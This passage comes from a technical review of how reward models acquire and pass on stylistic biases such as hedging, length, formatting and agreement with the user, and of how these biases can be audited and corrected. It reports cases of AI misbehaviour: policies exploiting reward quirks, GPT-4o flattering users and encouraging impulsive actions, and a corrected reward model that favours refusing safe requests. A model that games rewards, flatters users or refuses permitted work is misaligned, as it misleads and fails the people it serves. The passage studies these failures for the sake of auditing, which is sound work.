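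Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher. In one of the Skywork models, removing the hedging direction cut the average reward gap between good and bad responses from 20.2 to 5.2, although the model ranked them about as accurately as before. Most of that gap therefore lay along a direction that was supposed to represent hedging. If a developer trained a policy on the altered rewards with the same β, the training would push it much less strongly towards good responses.

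Removing the length direction raised average accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8% when reward models picked the best of 64 answers to a mathematics problem. Nearly all of the gain came from the OpenAssistant model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The newer models hardly changed, so the padding that distorted their scores in the controlled test may seldom determine which of a policy's own answers scores highest.

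### Agreement with the user

A user might write "I think the answer is…" and suggest something. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion to the prompt. The reward models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Here they tried to remove a direction for agreement, and the result was much worse than for hedging. The table gives simple averages over the same four sets of questions:

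| Reward model | Sides with a wrong suggestion, though right without it | Sides with a right suggestion, though wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant | 67% → 64% | 44% → 29% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 52% → 50% | 82% → 28% |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 29% → 24% | 39% → 27% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 26% → 18% | 44% → 26% |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 46% → 35% | 47% → 26% |

Useful agreement fell more than harmful agreement in every reward model. In the AllenAI model, useful agreement fell by 54 points and harmful agreement by 2. On mathematics, that model's harmful agreement rose from 76% to 89%.

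This is to be expected, because when a reward model can't determine the answer, the user's suggestion may be the best evidence it has. A useful model gives the suggestion more weight when its own confidence is low, and subtracting one fixed direction from every answer can't make that adjustment. The experiment concerns agreement about facts, so it doesn't settle whether a tester could remove a direction for flattery, which is closer to register.

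### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues use these results to divide biases into simple and complex ones. The simple biases are length, hedging and position (a preference for answers in a certain place in a list), which can be reduced by removing one or a few directions. The complex biases include agreement with the user and a preference for text that resembles a particular language model's. They suggest that complex biases are entangled with real signs of quality, so correcting one tends to move the problem elsewhere. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) makes this argument about fixes for single biases in general.

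The division is useful as a record of what worked. Fein and colleagues also offer evidence that it reflects how the models represent these attributes, and this evidence is mixed. They trained a simple classifier to tell two groups of texts apart from their hidden states, removed the direction it used, and trained another classifier on what was left. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. If the models store a bias along one direction, the score should start high and fall to about 0.5:

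| Bias | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Hedging | 0.81 to 1.00 | 0.52 to 0.56 |
| Length | 0.84 to 1.00 | 0.51 to 0.77 |
| Position | 0.64 to 0.94 | 0.51 to 0.54 |
| Resemblance to a language model's style | 0.66 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.62 |
| Useful or harmful agreement | 0.49 to 0.77 | 0.38 to 0.53 |

Hedging fits the theory well. Style is supposed to be complex and position simple, but they behave much alike, and in most of the reward models more of length remains after removal than of style. The last row differs from the others because it tests whether a classifier can separate agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones, and it mostly can't. That helps explain why removal harms both kinds of agreement, but it doesn't show that the models spread agreement itself over many directions. The division into simple and complex doesn't reliably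 predict the result for an untested register such as warmth, so a tester has to build the probe to find out.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the features its maker chose to look for. Movva and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on preference data, but these can also break a reward model's hidden states into thousands of components, only a few of which are active for any word. A tester then looks for components that change the reward and reads the texts that activate them.

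In an early attempt in 2024, researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a preference model with about 7 billion parameters, which had been trained on HH-RLHF. Some of the components they found related to manner. The reward for saying that Paris is France's capital rose when "Thank you. No problem!" surrounded the answer. Telling users they were right also raised rewards, while web addresses and repeated text lowered them. Switching off the relevant components usually reduced these effects without eliminating them, so other parts of the model must have contributed. It's unclear whether the method works better than reading high-scoring answers, guessing what they have in common, and editing a few to check. Wang and colleagues had less success looking for undesirable components that raise the reward than with their automated search, though they still consider the approach viable.

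Later work has done better by starting from a known attribute. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers with Markdown and matching versions without it. They picked the ten components that responded most strongly and consistently to the formatting, set them to zero, and rebuilt the hidden states from the rest. Across six Llama-based reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by 7.3 points on the Hard comparisons, fell by 5.1 on the Easy ones, and fell by only 1.0 where both answers had the same style. This is the pattern we would expect if the preference for Markdown had weakened. The gap between Easy and Hard accuracy shrank from 42 points to about 30, and much of what remains may be due to length, which also varies in that benchmark.

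The method applies to politeness as well as layout. Adding small marks of politeness to the worse answers lowered one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and suppressing the matching components raised it to 66.0%.

Most of the Markdown components were in the second to fourth layers of the network, which suggests that the models pick up formatting as a surface signal. However, Sun and colleagues searched only the first ten layers, because their sparse autoencoders were made for the underlying language model and rebuild the reward model's later layers badly. They could have missed anything that happens in those later layers. Even in the early layers, rebuilding the hidden states with nothing suppressed shifted the reward by 0.65 to 1.14 on average, so a tester who uses this method should compare the result with that rebuild as well as with the original model.

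Sun and colleagues also tried a cruder intervention, subtracting the average difference between Markdown and plain text from every hidden state. The reward models' average accuracy fell to between 48% and 60%. They conclude that the components must be separated first. But they subtracted the same amount from every text, including plain ones with no Markdown to remove, whereas Fein and colleagues subtract in proportion to how much is there. One of the reward models had 21% accuracy on Easy comparisons and 82% on Hard ones after the subtraction, so it had apparently come to strongly prefer plain text. The poor results seem more likely to come from subtracting too much than from a general failure of single directions.

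Researchers have also changed how the components enter the reward model or get their meaning:

- *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds the autoencoder into the reward model, so that each score traces back to a small number of components.
- *SAFER* (2025) selects components that differ strongly between chosen and rejected answers and asks GPT-4o which of them concern safety.
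- *BiasReducer* assigns a component to each named attribute in advance, and trains a separate one to absorb whatever all rewrites have in common, such as a rewriter's habit of tidying up.

*BiasReducer* can then rank the attributes on a new set of responses by how strongly each component varies with the reward, without data on which responses people preferred. A developer could run this on real user prompts to decide which registers to test first.

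### Ranking every one-word answer

Testers who can run a reward model on their own computers can score every possible answer, provided the answers are very short. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open-weight reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies include word fragments, emojis and bits of code, and have about 128,000 tokens in the models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Gemma. Every answer has the same prompt, so the prompt constant cancels when comparing one model's scores.

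The lists differ a great deal. One reward model put "love" near the top and ranked the obscure word "sonder" highly, while another from the same developer put "freedom" near the top. Christian and colleagues then had the ten models rank about 7,500 topics that internet users had voted on. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.55 (Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical order), and the correlation between a model's ranking and the users' ranking averaged 0.29. Auditors can therefore learn little about one reward model by testing another, even if both do well on the same benchmark.

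Some of the differences are purely a matter of form. The smaller details of the two lists include these scores:

| Token | Gemma-based, 2B | Llama-based, 3B |
|---|---|---|
| LOVE | 4.56 | 3.25 |
| Love | 4.28 | 2.67 |
| love | 4.34 | 2.28 |

The Llama-based model scores "WONDER" almost a full point above "wonder", which gives the capitalized version a 72% chance of being preferred under the Bradley–Terry formula. The Gemma-based model scores "WONDER" slightly below "wonder", so the preference for capitals isn't a general rule.

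Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive the words were, Christian and colleagues found this in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question, two for the "best thing" and eight for the "worst thing". They suggest this preference may contribute to chatbots' generic prose. Non-committal answers such as "depends" scored well for both the best and the worst thing. This contrasts with the penalty for hedging on factual questions, although the two studies used different reward models. The contrast is another reason to test hedging on several kinds of prompt.

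Longer answers have too many possible word combinations to test them all, but someone with the weights can calculate which word to swap next to raise the score. Using this technique, Christian and colleagues found that one reward model gave very high scores to ungrammatical strings full of emojis, bold markers and friendly exclamations. A policy that stays close to its reference model would rarely write such strings.

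These preferences seem to come partly from the language model on which the reward model is built. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models based on Llama favour words about individual agency, while those based on Gemma favour words about connection with others. The original language models show the same biases before any reward training, so cleaning the preference data may not be enough to remove a bias towards certain words.

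A single word can't be formal, hedged or well laid out in the way a paragraph can, so these rankings only suggest preferences to test for. They may be more useful for comparing two versions of the same reward model. A developer who retrains a reward model to remove a preference could rank the vocabulary before and after, then look for words whose rank changed unexpectedly.

### What the pairs put into the probe

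A probe captures whatever differs, on average, between the two sets of texts used to build it. If the warm answers in a set of pairs also contain more praise, the probe for warmth is partly a probe for praise, and removing it will affect both. Probes therefore have all the problems of rewritten responses, and they are harder to check because nobody can read a direction the way they can read a rewritten answer. Probes also depend on the kind of text. For open-ended prompts, Fein and colleagues built a new length probe instead of reusing the one from school mathematics.

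Even clean pairs may yield a direction that the model also uses for something else. Sun and colleagues found Markdown components in one reward model and suppressed them in another, called Tulu. Tulu's Hard accuracy rose from 34% to 62%, but its Easy accuracy fell from 92% to 54%. They suggest that Tulu also used those components to score clarity and structure. A developer can check for this by scoring pairs that differ in something unrelated, such as correctness or relevance, before and after removing the direction. The score gaps in those pairs should stay about the same.

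Outside auditors can rarely do any of this with the reward models behind commercial chatbots, because companies seldom release the weights. LLM judges give their verdicts in words, so even a developer with full access can't apply the formula r = w·h + b to them directly. For a company that trained a conventional reward model, a probe takes little work once it has a few hundred good pairs, and it can reuse the pairs from a rewriting experiment. If rewriting shows a penalty for hedging and removing the hedging direction makes most of it disappear, the two results support each other. If the penalty remains, either the probe missed part of what the model responds to or the rewrites changed something besides the hedge, and the developer should read the pairs again before trying to correct anything.

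## Training runs and deployed systems: which preferences reach users

A reward model's preference affects users only if the policy learns it. The idealised solution to the training objective, which weights each response by exp(r/β), gives a first estimate of how much it will learn. Suppose 10% of the reference policy's answers are formal, and formality adds 0.4 to the reward. With β at 0.1, a formal answer gets a weight of exp(0.4/0.1), or about 54.6, and a casual one a weight of 1:

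new share = (0.1 × 54.6) / (0.1 × 54.6 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.86

Formal answers go from 10% to 86% of the total, even though a gap of 0.4 means only a 60% chance of winning a single comparison. The result depends heavily on β and on how common the register was to begin with:

| Share before training | After, β = 1 | After, β = 0.2 | After, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 10% | 14% | 45% | 86% |
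| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 36% |
| 0.001% | 0.0015% | 0.007% | 0.05% |

This calculation assumes that every formal answer gets the same bonus, that formal and casual answers otherwise earn the same rewards, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training stops earlier and adjusts a network that can't set each answer's probability separately, so the actual figure may differ from 86%. The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward is equivalent to halving β.

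### When a preference grows and when it shrinks

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) drops the assumption of an equal bonus. It proves that, in the idealised case, training makes an attribute more common for a given prompt exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher among answers that have the attribute than among those that don't. This average gives extra weight to the highest rewards, so an attribute can become more common even when answers that have it earn a lower reward on average.

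Suppose one flattering answer in ten scores 1 and the other nine score 0, while every neutral answer scores 0.3. Flattering answers average 0.1, so an auditor who compares averages would conclude that the reward model prefers neutral ones. If the reference policy writes both kinds equally often, training with β at 1 lowers the flattering share to 46%. With β at 0.1 it rises to 99%, because strong training favours the few highest-scoring answers. An auditor should therefore check each group's highest scores as well as its average.

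The condition also doesn't depend on why an answer scores highly. Take the earlier invented reward model that does not reward formality but penalises typos, for which the naive estimate was 0.6 in favour of formal answers. With β at 0.1, a policy that starts with the same mix of answers, half of them formal, would drop nearly every answer with a typo. Because 60% of the clean answers are formal, the formal share would rise from 50% to 60% and stop there, even though formality itself adds nothing to the reward. If the 0.6 were a real bonus for formality, the share would reach 99.8%.

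Correlations are more useful for predicting a policy's behaviour than for measuring a preference, if they come from the policy's own answers to the same prompt. A rewriting experiment then helps show whether the drift in register is likely to stop early.

To test the prediction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions to which the user had added a wrong suggestion or objection, and had a language model write 64 answers endorsing the mistake and 64 correcting it. Open reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. A different language model then wrote N answers to each of the same prompts, and the reward model picked the best one. As N grew, the chosen answer agreed with the user more often on prompts where agreement had scored higher on average, and less often on the other prompts.

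Agreement about facts concerns content more than register, but the theorem applies to any attribute. The experiment is encouraging for audits, because scores measured on one model's text predicted the direction of change in another's. It doesn't show that an auditor can predict the overall change by counting prompts. After reinforcement learning, the policy agreed with users' mistakes more often than before, even though the reward favoured correction on most prompts. One possible reason is that the size of the change also depends on the starting policy. If the policy almost always gives the same kind of answer to a prompt, there is little variation for the reward to act on.

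The formula can also help check whether people's preferences are strong enough to explain a model's overuse of certain words. Juzek and Ward argue that learning from human feedback is at least partly responsible for this overuse in chatbots. Their raters slightly preferred abstracts with more of these words, which is equivalent to a reward gap of about 0.1. With β at 0.1, that gap would multiply the odds of such an abstract by 2.6. But "nuanced" became about 86 times as frequent between the two versions of Llama 3.2 that they compared. A gap of 0.1 could produce an increase that large only with β near 0.02, and raters tended to reject the abstracts containing "nuanced". Either the reward for such words was larger than the raters' preference implies, or much of the increase had another source, such as the worked examples in the training data.

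### Training on a preference for lists and bold type

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, followed a preference from the training data through the reward model to the policy. They began with pairs of answers that GPT-4 had scored and removed all those containing bold type or lists. They then added a few pairs in which the preferred answer had the formatting and the other was the same answer without it. After training reward models based on Llama 3 8B on each mixture, they counted how often the formatted version of an otherwise identical answer won:

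| Share of added pairs | Bold wins, after adding bold pairs | List wins, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

A developer reading a random sample of the training pairs for faults could easily miss seven in a thousand. These pairs probably had so much influence because only the formatting could explain their labels. In ordinary data, a response with a list usually differs from its alternative in other ways too.

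Zhang and colleagues next used four of their reward models to train policies. The starting model wrote five answers to each of about 59,000 prompts, and direct preference optimization trained it to prefer the highest-reward answer to the lowest-reward one. They then counted how many answers to a separate set of questions contained bold type or lists. The starting model already used both often, and all four trained policies used them more. The reward model with extra bold pairs produced the stronger shift towards bold type.

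Even the reward model with no added pairs increased the use of both formats, though it had chosen lists only 51% of the time when nothing else differed. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing formatted examples from the training data isn't enough. The typo example suggests that the policy's answers with lists may have scored higher because they were also more thorough. The method of choosing pairs could add to the effect, because it uses only the highest and lowest of five scores, so a tiny preference can decide which answer the policy learns to imitate.

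The shift was larger when training collected new answers along the way. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues started from a model with milder formatting habits and gave each method the same number of reward scores. One policy trained on all 60,000 prompts at once, while another trained on them in three rounds, using its latest version to answer each new batch. After the first round, a third of the prompts, the second policy used about as much formatting as the first did at the end of training, and it used more in later rounds. A policy trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that scores new answers throughout training, also ended up using more formatting than the first policy.

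Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the policy exploring and exploiting the reward during training. Two details of the set-up may also have contributed. They reset the reference policy after every round, so the penalty for drifting was then measured from the new habit. In the idealised case, with a bonus of 0.4 and β at 0.4, three such rounds would take a register from 10% to 23%, then 45%, then 69%. The penalty in the PPO run also began at 0.01, compared with 0.1 for direct preference optimization. Companies make such choices too, so a test of the reward model can't predict how large a habit will become without details of the training that will follow.

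The experiment used 8-billion-parameter models and covered only two kinds of formatting. But Demir and colleagues also saw small differences in reward by race and gender widen during training, so the growth isn't limited to formatting.

### Preferences that a policy never learns

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy may not learn some of the biases they found, because the rewarded text is so unlike what the policy writes. The clearest example is triple spaces between words. A policy learns only from answers it produces. If it writes 1.6 million answers, 16 to each of 100,000 prompts, a style with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each answer will almost certainly never occur. The register preferences most likely to reach users are those for styles the policy already uses occasionally, such as warmth, lists and confident phrasing.

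Even a strong preference for a common style can have little effect. Fein and colleagues found that the Llama-based Skywork-V2 reward model nearly always scored a flat wrong answer above a hedged one. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes training runs with the same reward model, in which a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy learned from general requests for 600 steps. The policy's stated confidence stayed where it had been before training. It rose only when the researchers also subtracted a penalty for length:

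| | No length penalty | Strongest length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only those would have seen shorter answers and no apparent harm. *Reward Bias Substitution* offers the explanation that hedges take up words, so a penalty on length discourages them, while the reward model already favours confidence. Shorter answers also leave less room for reasoning, which may account for some of the lost accuracy. An audit of the original reward model would have found the preference for confidence but couldn't have shown that a later change to the reward would bring it out.

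The same work proves that this limit is general. It constructs four reference policies that share a reward model, a correction for a bias, and a fixed set of test answers. Every possible score on the test set is the same in all four cases, but training succeeds cleanly in one case, and in another it makes the answers worse and shifts the policy towards a different bias. Even knowing the true quality of every test answer wouldn't help, because the test set doesn't show how often the policy writes each kind of answer. The proof shows that such cases exist but not how common they are. A tester can get some of the missing information before training by sampling and scoring answers from the actual starting policy.

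### OpenAI's goblins

One preference that reached users was for metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the company's models began using them more often with GPT-5.1. After that model launched in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked the investigators to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

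The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI looked again. This time it found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated in answers to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality, a setting that instructed the model to be playful and to "undercut pretension". Nerdy answers made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per answer as in the rest of ChatGPT's responses.

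OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, because it favoured the creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. If the words had made no difference, the figure should have been around half.

This preference audit took place after the preference had already reached users. It compared answers to the same task, so any constant the reward model adds for a given prompt cancelled out. But nobody replaced just the word "goblin" with another playful word and scored the answers again, which would have shown whether the reward favoured goblins specifically. It may have favoured playful metaphors in general, as OpenAI intended, with goblins as one common example. The 76.2% is a share of datasets and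 doesn't measure how much mentioning goblins raised the reward.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the habit spread to answers without them. OpenAI tracked both kinds of answer through training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each, though from different starting levels. It concluded that the policy had carried the habit over from the Nerdy training. OpenAI also describes a loop that can reinforce such a habit, in which the policy's answers become worked examples for later training and make the next model more likely to use the word. A search of GPT-5.5's worked examples found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate, but it also found many mentions of goblins and gremlins and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

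OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions fell in GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered it with the Nerdy setting. Employees noticed the habit as soon as they tried GPT-5.5 in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction against it to the prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and banned mentions of creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI had made the prompt public a few days before it explained the reason for the instruction.

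#### Which earlier test would have caught it

Most of the usual tests would probably have missed the goblins. A rewriting experiment would have tested for creatures only if someone already suspected them. An automated search might have suggested them if they had appeared in the sampled answers, but an LLM judge told to expect a playful assistant might have approved of them. Human raters could easily have approved too, since, as OpenAI says, a single "little goblin" in an answer can be charming. The problem is repetition across many answers, which a comparison between two answers can't reveal.

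*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the situation calls for. Identifying one therefore takes many comparable answers or a long conversation, along with a baseline of text written for similar purposes and readers. This suggests a way to test a reward model without guessing in advance which words it favors, such as "goblin". The tester samples many answers under the Nerdy instructions, groups them by prompt, keeps the answer with the highest reward in each group, and lists the words that are more common in those answers than in the full sample.

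Suppose one Nerdy answer in a thousand mentions a goblin, and the tester samples 100,000 answers in groups of 16. That gives 6,250 winners, one per group. If goblins don't affect the reward, about six of the winners should contain one. If an answer with a goblin always wins, about 99 will. The real preference was presumably somewhere in between, but even a count of 25 would be hard to attribute to chance after correcting for testing thousands of words.

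A person would still have to read the list and object. Many playful words should become more common under a reward for playfulness, and OpenAI didn't act when it first saw the increase in mentions of goblins. The test also couldn't have revealed the spread to other answers, because the reward wasn't applied to them. To detect that spread, OpenAI needed to count the words both with and without the Nerdy instructions during training, not only afterwards.

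### The GPT-4o rollback

A year before the goblin post, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it flattered users. Its post *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, which had made the model "overly supportive but disingenuous". A second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem therefore went beyond register, though an ingratiating manner was part of it.

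OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, each with its own weight. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI had tested many of the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably made the flattery worse because users sometimes rate agreeable answers higher.

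Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward takes 0.2 from a flattering answer and the reward from user ratings adds 0.6:

| Weight of main reward | Weight of user ratings | Total effect of flattery | Flattering share after training, from 10%, with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.04 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.12 | 27% |

Neither reward changes between the rows. Testing each reward separately would give the same two results before and after the update, so a tester has to score the pairs with the weighted total that the policy will train on.

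Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests of the finished model looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some worried about its change in tone and style. Sycophancy wasn't explicitly on the list for hands-on testing, and no test required for release measured it, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results and launched the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

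The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and it changed the model's instructions that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because, like the new reward, it relied on user approval, and Cheng and colleagues found that people tend to rate flattering advice highly. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the company had a better standard to test against. Before training, a tester could have written flattering and plain replies to the same personal problems and scored them with the combined reward. Higher scores for the flattering replies would have been a reason to stop, whatever the A/B test later showed. OpenAI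 hasn't released those rewards, so nobody outside the company can check whether this test would have worked.

### Why published failures can't give a success rate

The two cases show that a reward can change how a widely used chatbot writes, and that a company with far more access than any outside auditor can miss it. They are weaker evidence about causes. OpenAI investigated its own models with private data, and neither account reports retraining a model with only the suspect reward removed. After finding the source of the goblins, for instance, OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the training data, so the later results can't separate the effects of the two changes.

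Published failures also can't show how often audits work. If a tester had found before training that the Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins, those mentions would not have multiplied and OpenAI would have had little reason to write about them. Published cases are also skewed towards faults that users can easily spot. A mention of a goblin in a coding session is easy to notice, but a slight drift towards formality could affect every answer without prompting a complaint.

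To measure how often audits succeed, a developer would have to use the audit to predict which registers will become more common, record those predictions before each training run, and then compare them with the trained policy's behaviour. The comparison would have to include the registers that the audit had cleared. Shapira and colleagues' experiment comes closest to this, because they measured the reward gap first and the change in behaviour afterwards. However, it covered a single behaviour, and they tested the prediction by selecting among answers, without training a new policy.

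## Correcting a preference and deciding on release

Suppose an audit finds that formal answers score 0.4 higher than casual ones with the same content. Before changing the reward model, the developer should try to disprove the finding, for example by repeating the experiment with a different language model rewriting the answers. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an apparent preference for long bullet points nearly disappeared when they changed the rewriting model.

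The repeat also needs new prompts, because the largest of many estimates is usually partly due to chance. If a tester tries 40 attributes that have no effect, using 100 pairs for each, and the reward differences have a standard deviation of 2, the largest estimate will typically be nearly 0.5.

If the preference survives both checks, someone has to decide whether the product should have it. This means asking likely users about matters of taste and applying a written rule to matters such as flattery. If the preference is unwanted, developers need to correct it and then test the corrected reward model for both the original fault and its opposite.

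An invented example shows why. A reward model gives the better of two answers 0.5 more for its content and gives formal answers a bonus of 0.8. The developer's correction is too strong and turns the bonus into a penalty of 0.8:

| | Lead of the better answer when the worse one is formal | Lead of the better answer when it is the formal one |
|---|---|---|
| Before correction | −0.3 (wrong choice) | +1.3 (right choice) |
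| After correction | +1.3 (right choice) | −0.3 (wrong choice) |

A developer who tests only pairs in which the worse answer is formal will think the correction fully succeeded, even though the reward model is now as biased toward informal answers as it was toward formal ones. This overcorrection occurs with nearly every kind of remedy that researchers have tried.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

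Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the four reward models they had compared with people by adding rewritten examples to the training data, a method called counterfactual data augmentation. They looked for training pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute, such as jargon. GPT-4o then rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and the chosen answer stayed the same. A reward model can learn from such pairs that adding jargon doesn't make a worse answer the better one. Each attribute needed only 500 to 1,000 rewritten pairs. For lists and jargon, they also added 250 ordinary examples so that the reward model wouldn't see only artificial ones.

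Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. Two attributes account for nearly all of the improvement:

| Attribute | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Flattery | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
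| List structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the last two rows to overcorrection. The reward models already chose lists about as often as people did, and flattery slightly less often, so reducing both preferences moved the models away from human choices. The explanation is plausible, but the intervals for both rises include zero, as does the interval for the fall in length. The intervals treat the results before and after retraining as separate samples, but both come from the same pairs, so a paired analysis might have shown whether the changes were real.

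After retraining, the reward models chose jargon less often, but they hadn't learned when people accept it. They chose it in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly the human rate of 21%. But their miscalibration was still roughly 34%, which is about how often two unrelated sets of choices at those rates would differ. The training pairs couldn't have taught the models when people accept jargon, because it appeared only in the worse answer.

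A developer could add pairs in which the better answer has the attribute and needs it, such as a technical reply to an engineer. It would also be sensible to have GPT-4o lightly edit the chosen answers, because if it rewrites only the rejected ones, the reward model could learn to penalise GPT-4o's habits.

Correcting several attributes at once worked about as well as correcting them one at a time. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, and accuracy on RewardBench dropped by about 0.9%. The combined training left out lists and flattery, the two attributes that had got worse.

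### Separating length from content

Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, tried to teach a reward model to value content and ignore length. They treated a response as the product of both and created training pairs that varied one while holding the other roughly fixed.

Suppose a reference model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. GPT-4o mini rewrites A at B's length while trying to keep the meaning. If the reference model now prefers B, Kim and colleagues conclude that A had won because of its length, and they add a training pair in which B beats the shortened A. They also make a version of A of the same length but with worse content, for example with details removed, and add a pair in which A beats it.

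They began with about 50,000 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer. In 47% of these, changing only the length reversed the reference model's choice more than half the time. The resulting training set had 412,286 pairs. Full retraining on them changed a reward model with about 3 billion parameters as follows:

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where people preferred a much shorter answer | 24.9% | 49.3% |
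| RewardBench, Chat | 71.8% | 49.1% |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| RewardBench, Safety | 33.4% | 52.9% |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 42.0% | 49.5% |
| RewardBench, average | 48.6% | 50.6% |

Every new result in the last column is within three points of 50%, the score expected from guessing between two answers. The old reward model was wrong three times out of four when people preferred the much shorter answer. Kim and colleagues describe the new results as more balanced, but the new model seems to have lost the old one's preference for longer answers without getting much better at judging content. Its accuracy on ordinary chat fell by 23 points, while the average rose by 2.

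The labels may be partly to blame. The reference model, which also had only 3 billion parameters, rated B above the shortened A, and nobody checked that rating.

The corrected reward model nevertheless produced a better policy. Kim and colleagues trained one policy on each reward model and compared them on AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers against those of a reference chatbot. With the corrected reward model, the policy's answers were 45% shorter and won 32.6% of the time, up from 28.5%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. Short answers alone don't explain this, because a policy trained with a rival correction wrote slightly shorter answers and won only 11.3%. The corrected reward model must have been rewarding some useful quality in the policy's own answers that RewardBench barely measures. On factual questions in the harder RewardBench 2, where guessing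 scores 25%, the correction had raised its accuracy from 36.4% to 46.1%.

When Kim and colleagues retrained with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole network, accuracy on the shorter-answer pairs was only 24.8%. Bharadwaj and colleagues also used LoRA, with far fewer pairs, and changed their reward models' preferences substantially. Kim and colleagues kept the final scoring layer fixed, which may explain part of the difference.

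### Reweighting the pairs a developer already has

A developer can also keep the existing training pairs and change how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* describes a way to calculate the weights. The method first estimates how giving more weight to each of 74,508 pairs would change the reward model's errors on RM-Bench. It then solves for the weights that should reduce errors on the Hard comparisons, where the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and increase errors on the Easy ones. About 5% of pairs received negative weights, and their chosen and rejected answers were swapped for training.

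One version of the correction against length raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points and lowered Easy accuracy by 14.0, while the overall average fell by only 0.4. But on safe requests that the assistant should answer, Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. In these comparisons the better answer is a full reply and the worse one is often a short refusal, so the correction ended up favouring refusals.

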